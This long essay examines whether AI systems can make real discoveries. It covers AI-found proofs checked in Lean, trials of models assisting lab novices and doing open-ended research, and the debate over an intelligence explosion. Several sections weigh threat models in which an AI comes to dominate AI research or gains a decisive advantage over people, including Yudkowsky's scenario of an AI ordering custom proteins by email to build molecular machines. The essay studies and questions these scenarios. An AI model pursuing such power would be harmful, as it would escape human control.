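Thinking alone should achieve the most in mathematics, since a proof requires no apparatus. But the first claims that language models had solved open problems were false. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems that others still work on. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the unsolved ones. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that these solutions were already in print, so GPT-5 had done a useful literature search. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, had marked them "open" because he did not know of any solution.

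Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. The model found a family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least that fast for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ could be 0.014. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a paper to accompany it. The model can't have found the disproof by searching the literature, because the conjecture was still open.

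Nine experts can check one proof but not hundreds, so OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on Lean, a programming language for proofs. The user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's notation. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

The kernel cannot check whether the theorem means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, 3 minus 5 is 0 if both are entered as natural numbers, so a theorem that involves subtraction may differ from the one a reader has in mind. Lean also does not compare the code with a written paper. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.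 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper did not match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises OpenAI's claims that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent, using on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's most powerful service. About 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, but at that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

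OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, one had a sign error that also invalidated a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the share with Lean proofs as about 42 per cent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors.

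The model's success rate is hard to calculate. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and 372 is roughly 9 per cent of that. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company published only the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved more. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve too. A fuller record of successes and failures would also improve the evidence about stranded explorers.

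### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes one complex number and gives another, and it states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the numbers at which the function equals zero all lie on a single line. If so, the count of prime numbers up to any size can differ from a simple estimate by only a limited amount.

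Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the statement and the proof the next day, after members of their communities had run several independent checking programs. This is stronger evidence than most of the October manuscripts have, because the organisations also confirmed that the theorem was the right one.

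According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, choosing which approaches to pursue while Claude developed the arguments. He says Claude far outpaced him near the end. No one, including Alpöge, understands all of the proof yet.

Lean lets mathematicians rely on a result that nobody fully understands, just as Hadza hunters rely on bows they only partly understand. But mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true. They hoped a proof would also provide ideas for other problems, which requires someone to understand how it works. One team has made a start by cutting the 17 million lines to some 76,000, Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*.

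### What the models inherited

Claude used a zeta function that mathematicians had already invented and defined in code. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written the theory of such functions for Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, along with a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib is the only direct dependency of Alpöge's code, so the rest of the proof is in the new files. But Claude could have learnt many of the ideas in those files from the books and papers in its training.

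For several years, only Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, and Sebastian Ullrich wrote its code, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a difficult proof of his, and their success attracted attention and money. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that early projects to put major proofs into Lean needed teams of volunteers. Their work changed the environment for later mathematicians and models, much as an irrigation channel does for later farmers.

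AI's reliance on earlier human work is clearest in a result about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe the forces inside atoms. One of the Millennium problems is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI announced a proof of the first half in October, and a committee of five physicists accepted it in November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He knows of no similar starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is far off.

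Witten's remark suggests that the model supplied labour more than a new kind of insight. That labour has become cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the computing needed to find ten results the company released in August 2026 would have cost a customer about $2,000 in total. Mathematicians had had Balaban's papers for about forty years without completing the proof, so inherited mathematics, though necessary, doesn't explain why the proof came in 2026. As with Maxwell and Kirchhoff, something else must explain who succeeded among those who had the same material.

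Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Others released his 900-page draft on the day Alpöge announced his own proof. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, mathematicians are still checking the draft. If the proof holds up, one person with inherited mathematics and enough years could also do what Alpöge and Claude did in weeks.

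A program without hands or senses has now made important discoveries in mathematics, which counts against a strong version of the view that discovery requires a body. The program learnt from what people with bodies had written, so their experience of counting and measuring may have helped it indirectly. Because the discoveries were mathematical, they also do not show that a program can work with physical materials, which is how much of human technology began.

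### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which can be hard to write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British researchers who were trying to copy a new type of gas laser, and found that nobody succeeded from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had dealt in person with someone who had a working laser, and even that was sometimes not enough. For example, a certain electrical lead had to be short. Some builders, like the young hunter who copies his uncle's bow, got this right by copying the layout of a working laser without knowing that the length mattered.

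Models learn from written sources, so they may lack such knowledge or be unable to pass it on. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much models help beginners. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could search the internet and watch videos, and half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nobody taught them any techniques or told them which materials to use.

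The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

A difference of one person is almost no evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

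They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which also included measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. This analysis, which they had not planned, suggests that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 per cent of beginners would succeed at a task without a model, the best estimate is that 14 per cent would succeed with one, but the true figure could plausibly be from 7 to 26 per cent.

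People with models did get further on average. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of them grew the cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. But those who used the models most did no better at this than those who used them least, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may be better than text at conveying skills such as judging whether cells look healthy.

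The trial is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it first appears. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for people without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. They may have learned by watching videos. Part of the difficulty with the DNA task was a lack of accurate book knowledge, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

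The models also dated from mid-2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Newer models might prevent many of the mistakes about DNA sequences. It is less clear how much they would help someone whose hands are unsteady or who does not notice that the cells are dying.

### Robots and enzymes

A model can also direct a robot, which avoids having to teach a beginner. In 2023 Daniil Boiko, Gabe Gomes and colleagues described Coscientist, a system that used GPT-4 to plan two well-known types of chemical reaction and write the code for a robot to carry them out. When its code for a heating device failed, it looked up the device's manual and corrected the mistake. People still moved the plates of chemicals between machines.

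In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger experiment. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round. After about 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40 per cent. This shows that a model can improve a physical process by experiment if it has suitable equipment. But people had chosen the goal, built the laboratory and prepared the chemicals. The task was also of the kind that automated laboratories do best, because it involved repeating one procedure with different quantities.

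Whoever makes a new material also has to identify it correctly. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that in 17 days their A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the X-ray measurements and argued that the laboratory had made no new materials. They thought the software had mistaken known compounds for new ones.

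It can also be hard to tell who made a discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the *New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Both statements could be true, since a model may contribute a real idea after people have given it years of results. We would need to see what the researchers already knew and what they told Claude to know how much it contributed. The same problem arose with the theories that participants inherited in the Gothenburg wheel experiment.

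### Research without a proof checker

Laboratory work requires hands, but it also differs from mathematics in how quickly results can be checked. A model can use Lean to check quickly whether a step is valid, while a scientist may not find out for weeks whether an experiment was worth doing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work that also lacks a quick check but takes place entirely on a computer. If models struggle with that work too, the lack of a body can't fully explain their difficulties in the laboratory.

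Claude Opus 4.8 researched the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. One was about how to control the personality a language model adopts, and the other was about how to detect when a model for analysing tables is working with unfamiliar kinds of data. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 of its own computing time, extra computers for experiments and internet access. The original authors then marked Claude's papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

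The model did all the engineering. It repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two finished papers. Most of the colleagues Kirgis surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The model's initial ideas resembled the authors' own, but it abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In the personality project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. It asked other AI systems for reviews, and its own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. These reviews covered many of the faults the authors later found, but the model mostly responded by adding caveats and did not start again. It left more than half of its budget unspent.

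Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written what they were marking. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But a trial with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result, and both companies have since released stronger models.

The result fits the examples of trackers and manioc cooks, which suggest that people reason well when mistakes show up quickly. A failed proof shows up at once, and a model can try again thousands of times. In open-ended research, someone has to judge whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the test was poor. People usually learn this judgement from supervisors and from years of their own failures, and much of it is tacit. A model may be able to learn it too, but developers can't teach it just by checking answers. This difficulty also matters to forecasts of runaway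 improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research.

### Are models thinkers or a new kind of library?

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that people should stop thinking of them mainly as intelligent agents. Such technologies let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up what many buyers and sellers know, even though none of them knows it all. A model similarly sums up a huge body of text and lets people search, summarise and recombine it.

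If they are right, a high score is evidence about the people who wrote the text as well as about the model. This would explain why models are so good at examinations, which test what a culture has already written down. It also fits the case of the Erdős problems, which GPT-5 was falsely said to have solved when it had been very good at finding solutions that were already published.

Gopnik had tested the difference between imitation and innovation in earlier work with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. They asked children, adults and language models to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove for drawing a circle without a compass. The ruler goes with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven usually chose the teapot, and most of the models did so less often. The models were from 2023 or earlier, and such a short question can't show whether later models have overcome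 the problem.

The best reply to Farrell and his co-authors is that models have since produced results that were not in any library. Nobody had written down the arrangements that disproved Erdős's conjecture, and mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. Claude therefore did more than find and summarise the papers it learnt from.

However, Farrell and his co-authors compared models to markets and print, which also help to produce new things. New results from models therefore refute the claim that models only retrieve, but not the claim that they depend on culture. Human mathematicians also depend on culture and produce new results. As Turing argued in 1948, people absorb others' techniques before they add any of their own, so learning from culture does not rule out thinking.

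Some machines have learnt a lot without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learnt the board game Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to nil against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But people had supplied the rules, and every game ended with a clear winner, so the program could learn from millions of its own games. Lean gives similar feedback by checking whether a proof is correct, so models may increasingly improve at mathematics through their own attempts. Chemistry is harder to learn this way because a laboratory can't run a reaction millions of times overnight.

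Researchers could run a sharper test by training a model only on text from before a known discovery. For example, they could give it nothing later than 1860, including Faraday's experiments and Weber and Kohlrausch's measurement, and see whether it proposed the missing term that Maxwell added. Success would show that the model could take the step Kirchhoff missed, though it would still have started with other people's measurements.

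## The argument from apes and humans to superintelligent machines

Forecasts that AI will take over AI research go back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined a machine that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

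Good's argument is about designing machines. To argue that such a machine would also have great power over the world, later writers compared humans with chimpanzees:

1. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains.
2. That difference took humans from sticks and stones to spaceflight.
3. Machines can surpass human intelligence by at least as much.
4. A gain of that size would again bring an enormous increase in power.

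The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), compared our position relative to superintelligent machines to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* defends a modest form of his conclusion, arguing that an AI need not be all-powerful to have the kind of decisive advantage over people that people have over chimpanzees. But it credits that advantage to "intelligence and accumulated knowledge" together, and most of the dispute is about how much each contributed.

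### What evolution suggests about intelligence

Yudkowsky (2013) makes the most detailed case for the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so he thinks human brains differ from chimpanzee brains mainly in how they work and only partly in size. He also points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer.

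He finds another clue in the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's supply. If better thinking had stopped being useful, any improvement in the brain's efficiency would have let it shrink. Brains grew instead, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

This fits the cultural explanation equally well. Henrich thinks brains grew because accumulated know-how gave people more to learn. If so, a bigger brain was valuable only because of the culture around it. Yudkowsky also accepts that natural selection probably favoured intelligence more strongly over time, which could have hidden a rise in difficulty.

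Evolution improved brains from outside, whereas an AI could work on its own design. Yudkowsky compares this with a chain reaction in uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of further splits each split causes, is below 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. For an AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible.

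Computer chips show how this could speed up research. Suppose engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the latest chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5. These times add up to 36 months, by which point the speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen literally, but he thinks researchers who could speed themselves up would improve chips faster than the old trend.

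The calculation assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky had already noticed that science gains little from extra scientists, but he mainly blamed bureaucracy and poor communication, which might not hold back an AI. If the problems themselves have become harder, they will be harder for an AI too.

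### The cultural reply

Levy rejects the view that intelligence explains human success, including the progress from apes to spaceflight. He calls this view the "Martian model", after the film in which a stranded astronaut survives on Mars through scientific ingenuity. He thinks the fate of real explorers such as Franklin's crews shows that the model is false. He says intelligence was necessary, but that our species' mastery of the world has grown enormously in the last 50,000 of its roughly 200,000 years without a similar growth in intelligence.

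Levy adds that children copy even when they could do better by thinking. In a 1993 experiment, adults showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake held tines down, which let many sweets slip through. The chimpanzees turned the rake over, but the children copied the adults. Levy infers that copying local methods must have served people better than working things out for themselves.

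Yudkowsky agrees that people built all known technology with much the same brains, but he takes this as a reason to expect an AI to progress much faster than we have. Farming, printing and science greatly increased what people could do, even though nobody could use those gains to build a better brain. An AI could use its gains to build a better one.

A cause that everyone shares can still be necessary, so the stability of the human brain doesn't settle the matter. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee, Viki, in their home like a child. Human culture was available to her, but she could absorb little of it, and she learnt to say only about four words. Speech was a harsh test, because chimpanzees have poor control of their voices, but no ape raised by people has gone on to anything like a school education.

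Bostrom tried to separate intelligence from culture by pointing to isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who achieve things no other animal can, even without the help of a large society. He admitted in a footnote that this is hard to interpret, because the members of a band also learn from many earlier generations. The difficulty matters for his wider argument. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to part of his book, explains that he distinguishes a machine that thinks better than people from a collection of minds that achieves more by working together. He uses the gap between humans and other animals to illustrate better thinking, but if culture produced most of that gap, it instead illustrates what many minds can achieve together.

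### Hanson, Chollet and Christiano

The economist Robin Hanson debated these questions with Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. According to Kaj Sotala's summary, they disagreed most about whether a single AI could suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent, and Yudkowsky above 10 per cent.

In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson (2013) counts only three past jumps in the growth of human capacities: the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. He thinks all three came mainly from better ways to share innovations. The gains also spread more equally each time. Early humans could not pass their improved brains to chimpanzees, because the two species could not interbreed, whereas factory owners could copy a rival's machines. Hanson therefore expects AI to spread through the economy without any single project taking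 over.

Three events are few to generalise from, and Hanson himself calls them weak evidence. Yudkowsky objected that economists have studied only growth that human brains produced, so their models treat the brain as a sealed box. Hanson replied that people can invent theories about unfamiliar events too easily, and should prefer ideas that have already worked on familiar ones.

In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that language and culture seem to have come from several modest changes to the brain. Evidence that human and ape brains differ in some important way in their design would influence his view. He also thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, because most innovation comes in many small steps. Models have since advanced faster than that forecast suggested. He may still be right that innovation comes in small steps,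 if researchers can take them much faster than he expected.

According to *hanson debating yudkowsky jun 2011*, an online discussion of the live debate, Hanson held that social skills separated humans from chimpanzees, and someone asked whether a computer might acquire such a skill. That possibility is a serious problem for the cultural reply, because if a modest change made apes' descendants good at sharing knowledge, a modest change might do the same for machines.

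François Chollet, who later devised the ARC tests, made a broader case in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that a mind develops together with a particular body and surroundings, and doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for long. He added that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions. He wrote that no individual has designed a mind greater than their own, so a machine with such a mind would come from civilisation as a whole, which already improves itself without an intelligence explosion.

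In a reply the same year, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go within days. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, which shows that machines can sometimes do without inherited knowledge. However, a machine can't learn chemistry that way.

Chollet's point about individuals is also weaker than it sounds. Nobody had flown an aeroplane in 1900, but that was no reason to think nobody ever would. An AI company's machines would also start with the libraries and laboratories that civilisation has built, so the company is not comparable to a lone individual.

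Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepts that a small change may have made a great difference to apes, but denies that AI will develop in the same way. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. It could therefore miss simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities for millions of years. AI developers are trying to make useful machines, so they should find such changes early and improve their machines more steadily. Christiano predicted that the world's output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

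Yudkowsky answered that a machine with 95 per cent of the necessary technology may have less than 10 per cent of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but have not built spacecraft. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a reaction, it was almost ready to do so but was producing far less power.

Since then, models have passed through many useful intermediate stages, which supports Christiano's view. But on some tests their scores have risen from near zero to near the maximum in little more than a year, so smooth progress in research could still look sudden to people outside the field.

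### Whether the gain can happen only once

Humans may have gained most of their advantage by crossing a threshold, perhaps when they learned to pass on knowledge. If so, machines may not be able to repeat that gain, because the benefit of starting to pass on knowledge comes only once. A machine that did it slightly better than people might then be only a valuable addition to the economy.

Yudkowsky responds to this objection by arguing that communication can't be the full explanation, because even chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably never understand linear algebra. He also argues that humans may not be far past the threshold, since they have to teach each other slowly in words, whereas machines could copy a complete skill. But he grants that improving an existing ability to accumulate knowledge might matter less than acquiring it.

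A simple calculation shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose a group makes 10 discoveries in each generation and passes on a fraction *f* of everything it knows. Its stock of knowledge settles at

10 / (1 − *f*)

The group has 10 discoveries if nothing survives, 20 if half survives, and 1,000 if 99 per cent survives. In this case, the larger gains come well after the group has begun to accumulate knowledge. But if libraries already preserve nearly everything, better memory adds little, and progress depends on how fast people or machines discover new things.

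Yudkowsky's main answer is that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already. Humans can't rewrite their own brains, add more brain when a problem requires it, or reason through a billion steps without a mistake. This is a good reason not to assume that human abilities are the limit, but we can't infer from it how much a machine would gain from going beyond them.

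### Can machines accumulate culture?

Levy sees no obstacle in principle to machines with a culture of their own. He suggests that they could simulate different ways of learning from one another and adopt the best. If so, the cultural reply is compatible with superintelligence. It implies that the most capable machines will be those that share and improve knowledge, and that a single isolated machine will be less formidable than its test scores suggest.

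Machines already copy skills much better than people do. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can make an exact copy with all its skills. The copy would not have to build up its own speed, as the students who inherited recipes in Derex's computer game did.

Exact copying could also help large groups work together. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move, and he won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky notes that machines could have copied their best player's skill to all the others. Yudkowsky later learnt that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' online discussions, so the game is a poor measure of how well human groups think.

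Copying only spreads what one machine knows. For machines to accumulate culture, later ones must also add something. Jonathan Cook and colleagues tested this in 2024 with small learning programs called agents. In one task, the agents had to work out a hidden sequence by trial and error. In another, they had to visit places in a grid in the right order. Each new agent could watch one from the previous generation for part of the time, then had to work alone.

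The agents' performance rose over the generations, and they did better than agents that had learnt alone with the same total experience. In Derex's game with people, those who learnt alone did better. The generations of agents may have had the advantage because an agent that trains for a long time can become stuck in its early habits, while a new one starts afresh. Agents also needed to balance watching with exploring, and those that trained beside a very reliable expert tended to depend on it too much.

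These were simple tasks with clear scores. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues tried something closer to Good's idea with a programming agent that rewrote its own code. They kept an archive of earlier versions and let new versions start from any of them, including some with poor scores. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the software problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. Versions of the experiment without the archive did worse, which fits the view that variety helps a culture to improve.

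Zhang's agent improved the tools around its language model but left the model itself unchanged, much as people have improved their tools without changing their brains. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, came a little closer to improving the model itself. It used Gemini models to propose changes to programs, tested them automatically and built on the best. One of the results created a weak feedback loop by reducing the time needed to train Gemini by about 1 per cent.

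In 2024 Eleni Nisioti and colleagues had groups of language models play a game in which players combine items to discover new ones. Groups whose members changed contacts over time did better than groups in which everyone always shared with everyone else. Derex and Boyd had found much the same with people.

In an experiment that Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes reported the same year, cooperation varied greatly between models. Twelve agents could give resources to one another, and each gift was worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. After each generation, the six most successful agents stayed, and six new agents that could read their strategies replaced the others. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over ten generations and ended up richer, while those based on GPT-4o did not. A group of intelligent machines may therefore fail to develop the cooperation that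 Pinker thinks human knowledge depended on.

A machine culture can also decay. In *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that they had trained each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one. Rare information disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that quality held up much better if each generation also kept the original data. Human cultures have libraries for the same reason, and people also test ideas against the world and discard those that fail.

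Machines may lack variety too. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. If competing companies' models give such similar answers, adding more models may not produce many new ideas.

Levy's optimism depends on intelligent machines needing a variety of views. He argues that people are poor judges of their own theories but good at finding faults in other people's, so science works best when scientists disagree. Machines would therefore have a reason to keep humans flourishing as a source of different views. This last step is the weakest part of his argument. Machines might find it easier to create their own variety, and even if they needed human views, they might need only a few humans. Levy concedes that machines might simulate variety well enough, or be so intelligent that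 they could do without culture, and says he has given nothing "like a decisive argument" against a dangerous outcome.

For now, machine and human culture are hard to separate. In 2023 Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, including Henrich and Derex, used the term "machine culture" for culture that machines generate or help to pass on. Go players, for example, have learnt new moves from programs. But people don't always keep what they learn from machines. In an earlier experiment, Brinkmann and others placed an algorithm in a chain of people solving planning problems. The person after the algorithm did better, but the improvement soon disappeared further down the chain because people drifted back to their usual strategies. Machines that learn directly from other machines would not drift back to human strategies, though they might have fixed tendencies of their own.

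### How much faster thinking can speed up research

Even machines with an excellent culture would have to wait for experiments. Suppose a share *p* of the time a project takes is thinking and the rest is waiting for cells to grow, equipment to arrive and so on. If thinking becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*):

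| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 91 | 100 |

Yudkowsky makes a related point with his uranium example. In the first reactor, where *k* was 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If none had come out late and *k* had been the same, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. He accepts that building new instruments could delay an AI in the same way.

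But he doubts that waiting holds back most research today. Astronomers and particle physicists use every minute of their machines' time, whereas many other laboratories close at night so that people can sleep. He argues that those laboratories would stay open if equipment were the main limit. This observation is clever but proves less than he suggests. A laboratory may close because night staff are expensive, and its cells grow at the same speed whether or not anyone is there.

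The better reply is that good thinking also reduces the number of experiments. If researchers need only a fraction 1/*e* as many, the speed-up becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*)/*e* + *p*/*s*)

With *p* at 0.3 and a fifth as many experiments, the ceiling rises from 1.43 to about 7.1. The original formula leaves out the fact that researchers can also run experiments side by side if they can pay for more equipment.

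Drug development illustrates both the reply and its limits. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. A machine that could choose better candidates would prevent many failed trials, but finding out whether a drug is safe after five years of use would still require people to take it for five years.

Simulation can replace some experiments, as it has in the study of proteins. In 2013 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would work out how proteins fold, order custom proteins by email and use them to build molecular machines. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein's shape. It had learnt from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined over several decades, mostly by experiment. AlphaFold saves biologists a great deal of work, but it has not led to the molecular machines Yudkowsky imagined. It shows that simulation can depend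 on a large inheritance of past experiments, but because it can't plan a project, it doesn't show what a more general machine could do.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has an interest in the matter, tried to estimate the overall effect in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed that economists should measure the "marginal returns to intelligence", as they measure the returns to labour or land. He listed things that limit these returns, including slow experiments, missing data, unpredictable systems, laws and the limits of physics. Even so, he thought AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

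That is a tenfold speed-up, which is possible under the first formula only if biologists spend at least 90 per cent of project time thinking. That seems unlikely, so Amodei's case depends on machines needing fewer experiments and inventing better ones. He points to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. Nobody realised for about 25 years that it could be used to edit genes. Much of that delay was because nobody had thought of the idea, though scientists also spent part of the time learning how the system worked.

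### AI research as the exception

AI research might escape most of these delays, because its experiments run on computers. Better software also improves the AI systems doing the research, so whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times that software doubles in quality when the total research behind it doubles. If machines do all the research, and their output is proportional to the quality of their software, each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time and progress accelerates, while if *r* is 0.8, each takes about 15 per cent longer and progress slows.

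In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated *r* at about 1.2, but thought it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. Some values in that range would lead to an explosion and others to a rapid slowdown, so we can't yet tell from the evidence which to expect.

Computing power may also be a bottleneck. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to study whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. They found that extra researchers could do so easily under one set of assumptions, but hardly at all once the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier was taken into account. If the second result is right, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers.

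The formulas also treat thinking as a single quantity. In the trial where Claude wrote two papers on AI, it was limited by its judgement about which ideas to pursue, not by time or equipment. Running such a system a hundred times as fast would produce more papers but not necessarily better ones. Later models may well have better judgement.

Inventions also have to spread before they change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this will take decades for AI, because organisations and laws change slowly. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, since their owners had to rearrange whole buildings around electric motors.

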